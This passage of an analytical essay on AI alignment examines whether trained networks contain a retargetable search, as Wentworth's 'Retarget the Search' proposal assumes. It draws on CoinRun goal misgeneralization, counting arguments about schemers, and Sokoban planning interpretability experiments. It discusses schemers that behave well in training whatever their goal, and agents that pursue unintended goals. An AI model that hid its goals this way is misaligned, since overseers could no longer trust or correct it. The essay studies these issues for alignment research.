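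Critics have mostly defended a different way of counting. One reader, commenting on the essay, argues that possibilities should count for more when they are simpler to specify. "The goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", so this rule would make a randomly filled slot likely. The argument is coherent, but it assumes there is a slot for the goal. It also requires a program that could get through training with any goal, as a schemer could, since it would behave well whatever it wanted. The same reader accepts that this is far beyond the CoinRun policies. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the argument using a vast space of possible goals, on the condition that there is no good reason to expect training to favour the rarer ones.

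Small policies seem to learn goals close to whatever predicted reward in training. Agents that differed only in their random seed preferred a yellow gem or a red line to different degrees, but these preferences followed features of the object they had trained on. Another reader of the essay points out that Langosco and colleagues largely repaired the CoinRun agent by randomizing the coin in about 2% of levels, although countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. These results count against treating all goals as equally likely, though the learned goal may still not be the intended one.

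The evidence on reductionism is more mixed. Brown and Young found that agents whose training goals had more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. The agents seem to have accumulated attractions rather than stored a goal in a slot, where each new goal would replace the last. The roughly additive effects of the two vectors in the maze network also suggest accumulation. But reductionism goes too far in claiming that a goal is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour. In Heist, adding a number to one layer's activations sent the player to the green key instead of the blue one. The edit changed some state inside the network that affected the player's destination, and watching unedited play would not have revealed that state.

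Belrose and Pope reply in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. This doesn't follow. Changing $g$ changes where the grid planner goes because $g$ controls the moves. A program's behaviour also can't change in a fixed environment unless something in the program changes, so by the same test the program is more basic than its behaviour.

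CoinRun gives limited support to the hospital example. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall while the actor kept going right, so a network can contain something that looks like an objective without pursuing it. However, the actor never used the critic's estimates to choose its moves, whereas the hospital system picks its plans by score. A policy that searches through plans would be a better comparison, but nobody has shown that these small policies search this way.

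Separating out the goal does seem wasteful for a policy that has only one. The CoinRun network would gain nothing in training from being able to head elsewhere. With several goals, though, the resources needed for separation have to be weighed against those needed to learn the same skill repeatedly. Twenty-five lookup tables, one for each target on the five-by-five grid, take up 25 times as much space as one, while the planner needs only a different value of $g$ for each target. Millidge objects to full separation, which would cover every possible goal, but a network could save a lot of capacity by sharing its navigation among just the few targets it encounters.

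This could be tested by training networks of the same size on one, two, four and eight targets in the same mazes, with a picture in each maze showing which target is rewarded. If separation becomes more useful as targets are added, then copying activations from a run with one target into a run with another should redirect the player more reliably in networks trained on more targets. A further test would leave one target out of training. A network with a general route-finder might reach that target after learning only to recognize it, while a network with a separate routine for each target would have to learn a new routine.

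## What does retargeting the search require, and do small networks supply it?

A network that used one route-finder for many targets would need an input that specifies the current target, and anyone who found that input could change the target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes controlling advanced AI systems this way, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would first find the system's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. They would next find the internal process that searches for plans. Then they would make the concept the target of the search, either by setting the search's input or by rewiring what leads to it.

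Alignment researchers distinguish choosing a good objective (outer alignment) from getting a trained system to pursue it (inner alignment). People usually class the CoinRun agent's failure as an inner alignment failure. Wentworth argued that retargeting would eliminate such failures, because researchers would set the internal target themselves. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and he doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that researchers would have to retarget repeatedly during training, so that a system with the wrong target never had time to become capable.

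### Two assumptions and the factorization they need

The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, as Hubinger and colleagues thought it might. It also assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds studying the same world tend to form the same concepts. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will probably have a concept close to the one its designers have in mind. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that researchers would need tools good enough to translate the system's internal logic, work out what its variables refer to, and edit them cleanly.

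The assumption about search requires a representational factorization, $\pi(a \mid s) = f(s, g)$, in which $f$ is the search and $g$ is its target. Because the purpose is to give the search a new target, $f$ must work for targets that the system never pursued in training. The search and its target don't need separate weights if researchers only set the input $g$. Rewiring comes closer to requiring a structural factorization, because researchers would have to change the weights that set the target without damaging the weights that do the searching.

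The assumption about concepts requires a different kind of separation, in which the network represents the new target whether or not it is pursuing it, and in a form the search can use. Suppose the planner on the five-by-five grid also has a coin detector. If the detector outputs the coin's row and column, someone can connect it to $g$ and the player will go to the coin wherever it is. If it outputs only "coin" or "no coin", it can't supply the location that $g$ needs, even though the program has both a search and a concept of a coin. The CoinRun network may not even have both of these.

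Wentworth still holds this view. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (December 2025) keeps the order of work from *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023): first understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, then look through an AI's concepts for a good target, then retarget the search. He calls this a median plan among many possible ones. He mostly researches natural abstraction, because he thinks that is where most plans get stuck.

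Wentworth's update illustrates natural abstraction with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe it with those three numbers. The update reports progress on understanding such structure in the physical world, but describes the question of how trained networks represent it as much more open. It offers no new evidence that trained networks contain a retargetable search.

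One reader of the update doubted that concepts such as love and humour are natural for a mind built differently from ours, and found it hard to imagine how to point a search at human values, even if the search were retargetable. The difficulty of specifying a target mostly disappears in a small game, where the target can be a coin or a cell on a grid. Small networks are therefore a better test of the assumption about search than of the one about concepts.

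### What counts as a search

In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. He was answering the many readers who took "search" to mean listing possible plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone with a tight calendar who is planning a trip to the grocery store, for instance, can start by looking for a free slot and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. Their calendar is the tightest constraint, and it rules out most plans before they consider any in detail.

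A search of this kind is retargetable by definition, since it accepts different goals. Wentworth also argues that training might produce one. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is easier if one first finds a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and a procedure that accepts any destination can do both. He also argues that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that one general procedure takes less space than many specialised ones if the problems vary enough.

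Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for internal search, disputed the claim about compactness in the comments, saying that standard training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. The rest of the post still persuaded Vendrov that such searches were more likely than before. The argument from subproblems seemed to Vendrov to apply only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly. The CoinRun and maze networks pass each image through their layers only once, so on this view they are unlikely to contain a search that calls itself.

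The definition is also very broad. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, pointed out that it seems to include a formula that solves a whole class of equations in one step, without weighing any alternatives. *Searching for Search* says that we don't really know what search is, or which kinds of algorithm to expect networks to learn. This matters less for retargeting, because what the proposal needs from the search is a goal input. A policy with a goal input can be redirected even if it doesn't search. A program that searches thoroughly for routes to one corner may have no input for any other destination.

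### Would the old heuristics still work?

Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, agreed in the comments that retargeting was a baseline worth considering but thought its assumption about search would probably turn out false. Shah argued that this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so it needs strong evidence, and the arguments for it seem weak. Shah also argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the rules of thumb that pick out promising options, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good plans to compare.

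If that is true, changing how the model chooses among its plans may achieve little. Suppose a CoinRun player generated ten plans for reaching the right-hand end and picked the safest. If someone made it pick the plan that came nearest to a coin on the left instead, it would still go right, because all ten plans do.

Wentworth objected that this treats search as guessing and checking, whereas algorithms such as A* build heuristics into the search. Shah replied that A* makes the problem worse because it needs a heuristic as well as a goal. The heuristic is usually very specific to the goal, and it is unclear how anyone would find the right one for a new goal.

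A* finds routes by keeping a list of cells that it has reached but not yet examined. For each cell $n$, it adds the number of steps taken to get there, $c(n)$, to an estimate of the steps still to go, $e(n)$. It always examines the cell with the lowest total next, and it stops when that cell is the target. The estimate is the heuristic. One choice is the straight-line distance to the target $g$:

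$$e(n) = \sqrt{(x_n - x_g)^2 + (y_n - y_g)^2}.$$

Another is a table, learned in training, of how many steps each cell is from the top right corner.

Suppose the grid is empty and the player starts at the left end of the middle row. In training, the target was always the top right corner, six steps away. Someone now changes the target to the bottom left corner, two cells below the player. The straight-line estimate contains $g$, so the estimate changes automatically. The starting cell has a total of $0 + 2 = 2$, the cell below it has $1 + 1 = 2$, and the corner has $2 + 0 = 2$. Every other cell A* has reached has a total above 3, so A* examines only those three.

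The table still contains distances to the top right. The starting cell has a total of $0 + 6 = 6$, and so do all 15 cells in the top three rows, because each lies on a shortest route to the old target. The cell below the player has a total of $1 + 7 = 8$, and the new target has $2 + 8 = 10$. A* therefore examines all of the top three rows, then all of the fourth, before it reaches the new target.

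| Estimate used | Cells examined, top right corner | Cells examined, bottom left corner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned table for the top right corner | 7 | 21 |
| Straight-line distance | 10 | 3 |
| No estimate | 24 | 5 |

These counts include the start and the target and assume that ties are broken in the search's favour. For the new target, the table is much worse than no estimate. The search still finds the shortest route eventually, because neighbouring entries never differ by more than one step. But a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per move, so it might have to act before the search reached the target. A player that skipped the search and stepped to the neighbouring cell with the lowest entry would walk to the top right corner whatever $g$ was.

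The table also supports Shah's point about efficiency. It is the best of the three for the target used in training, and its advantage would grow in a maze with walls, where minimising straight-line distance leads into dead ends. A training process that rewarded speed and never changed the target would favour the table.

One part of Wentworth's reply is that a system can generate heuristics by relaxing constraints. It ignores some of the rules, solves the easier problem and uses that solution as a guide. For example, ignoring walls gives straight-line distance as a heuristic. The same procedure works for any target, so a system that contains it doesn't need a stored heuristic for each goal.

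The other part is that heuristics often depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. Wentworth's example is a person short of time, who should find a free slot first whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. On a grid where a wall with a single gap separates the two halves, "go through the gap" is a good rule for every target on the other side. He thinks such rules are common because the constraints of an environment, such as walls or a shortage of time, stay the same when the goal changes.

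Both kinds of heuristic exist, so the disagreement is about which kind training produces. Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill a system with goal-specific shortcuts if the system only ever had one goal. Shah's point seems right for the simplest policies, such as the CoinRun agent's.

### Redirecting only the outermost call

Wentworth had a different kind of system in mind, in which one search process serves many subgoals. In Heist, for example, the player always ends at the gem but first has to find routes to keys and locks in different places. A retargetable route-finder could be useful there even though the final goal never changes. This answers Shah's question for games with enough subgoals, but it hardly applies to CoinRun, where the player has almost no intermediate destinations.

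It also raises a new problem. If some part of the system keeps giving the search new targets, that part determines what the system does, and fixing the search on one target would disable that part. Shah asked whether the proposal was to remove it and substitute a fixed concept. Wentworth answered that researchers should redirect only the outermost call, which starts the whole process. The system could then keep setting its own subgoals to serve the new target.

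In Heist, redirecting the outermost call would mean replacing "get the gem" with a goal such as "get to the top left corner" and leaving the player to work out which locks are in the way. The offset that sent the player to the green key instead of the blue one probably acted lower down, on the choice of the next subgoal or on the network's record of which keys remain. Finding the outermost call could be hard. Another reader noted that a system may also run searches for facts, such as where a friend is likely to be this evening. Redirecting such a search towards a desirable answer would give the system false beliefs instead of a better goal.

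Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this architecture, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. The argument about inefficient search didn't clearly apply to it either. But Shah expected trained systems to be tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search, and wasn't sure where such a system would store its concepts.

Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, since people already take on very varied tasks. For example, one person's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth added that most people seldom use this ability and mostly rely on solutions they already have, so a person with a permanently fixed target would behave very differently from a normal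 human.

A third commenter on Wentworth's proposal used Stockfish to make Shah's point. Stockfish is a chess program that combines a general search with highly specialized methods for judging whether a position is winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but its judgements about winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter thought that good heuristics multiply a program's speed, so a general algorithm might be hopelessly slow, not just a little worse.

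Redirecting the outermost call doesn't fully answer this. A retargeted Stockfish could still use whatever information it has about how pieces move, but it has no general procedure for making new heuristics. Wentworth answered that systems this specialized won't be the general AI systems that pose most of the risk. Another reader suggested that a retargeted system might pursue its new goal inefficiently but well enough, provided it didn't have to compete with unaltered systems.

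Under Wentworth's answer, the point still holds for small policies, because they are as specialized as Stockfish and often more so. Training puts little pressure on a small network to be general, so finding a general search in one would be modest evidence against Shah's expectation. In one game, researchers have found a search inside a small network and worked out much of its mechanism.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

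Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes impossible. Solving a level takes planning, and the four boxes and four squares allow many different routes.

The networks researchers have studied have three layers with a memory, and they run through all three layers three times before each move. The memory lets them continue a computation from one move to the next, which the CoinRun and maze networks can't do. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso and Taufeeque, 2024) describes a network with 1.29 million parameters, about a third as many as the maze network. These networks learned from reward alone, with no built-in planning algorithm.

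Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in one such network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For every square of the board, they trained probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board, so the network had evidently computed much of this information.

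When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to marked squares. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the squares until they met. Some paths led to dead ends, and the network then replaced them. In one level, it changed which square it planned to push a box to. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted plan became more accurate during the wait.

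To check that the plans controlled the player, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". They added it to the network's memory at the square they wanted to change:

$$m'_{x,y} = m_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They built levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. During play, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and repeated each test with vectors from untrained probes.

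| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, untrained probes | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the player's routes, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. Success required solving the level, so these figures also show that the network stayed competent after the edit, which the path probabilities in the maze experiments couldn't show.

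### How the search works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that such plans can be read without probes, because individual channels in their network hold them. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which a box will move right, and others mark moves in the other directions or moves by the player. In total, 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan.

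They tested this by erasing the memory each group of channels stored from earlier steps. Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to group size. Editing the box and player channels changed the player's next move in 88.1% of cases.

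The weights between these channels carry out the search. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a marked square. One set of weights detects the box and activates the "box right" channel beside it, and another does the same next to the marked square. The extension weights then copy the activation one square at a time, to the right from the box and to the left from the marked square, until the two paths join. Separate weights let a path turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so another path can take over. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

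Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four networks trained from other random seeds. The extension weights support Wentworth's side of the debate about heuristics, because they encode how boxes move and would be just as useful for pushing a box to any other square. But the network also seems to have heuristics for avoiding positions from which it can't win. A rule against pushing boxes into unmarked corners would work well for the usual goal but be useless if someone wanted the boxes in the corners.

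One edit improved the network's search without changing its goal, which is rare. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they could join. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, whereas the original failed on any above 15 by 15. They used a simple classifier to choose the moves on these boards, because the network's own last layers accept only one board size. Larger multipliers could make the plan loop.

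### Did any edit change what the agent was trying to achieve?

These edits changed the planning but not the goal. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the boxes still ended up on the marked squares, and any other result would have counted as a failure. Taufeeque and colleagues changed individual moves and strengthened the search. *Pacing outside the box*, a post about earlier work on the same network, describes a longer-term plan to detect learned planners automatically, understand their goals, and modify either the goals or the planning.

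Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether mesa-optimizers exist, because it plans internally and has learned to value plans. The evidence for internal planning is very good, but the evidence for an editable objective is weaker because the network's values are partly built into how it searches.

The network's preference for short routes is an example. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but the network does not choose routes by comparing stored penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. It seems to favour whichever path connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest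 because paths grow one square at a time. There is no stored step penalty to change, so a researcher would have to alter the search itself to make the network indifferent to length.

Something similar may be true of the marked squares. The network uses their positions to start paths and to stop paths from running past them, and eight channels mainly record where they are. Someone who wanted the boxes elsewhere might have to change all of these consistently, whereas the grid planner has a single $g$. The researchers also can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, a choice of subgoal that anyone trying to retarget the search would want to understand.

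The Sokoban work also shows how a search can mislead someone who infers goals from behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. According to the paper, the circling gives the network time to plan, but an observer might conclude that the player likes walking in circles. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

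In the maze network, researchers could send the mouse to a new place by editing channel 55, though mostly towards the top right. Nobody has identified the process that finds the route. In Sokoban, researchers understand the route-finding in detail and can change the route reliably, but they haven't sent the boxes to a new destination.

The closest equivalent of the channel 55 edit would be to move the activations that record a marked square to an ordinary floor square. If the backward path then started from that floor square and the player pushed a box there, the search would have used a new target. As with the cheese, though, the edit might only have made the network represent a marked square in the wrong place. A harder test would leave those activations alone and change the weights that start the backward paths, so that the paths started from some other kind of square, such as one of a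 new colour. If the player then solved levels by covering the new squares and ignored the marked ones, that would be retargeting in the sense Wentworth proposed.
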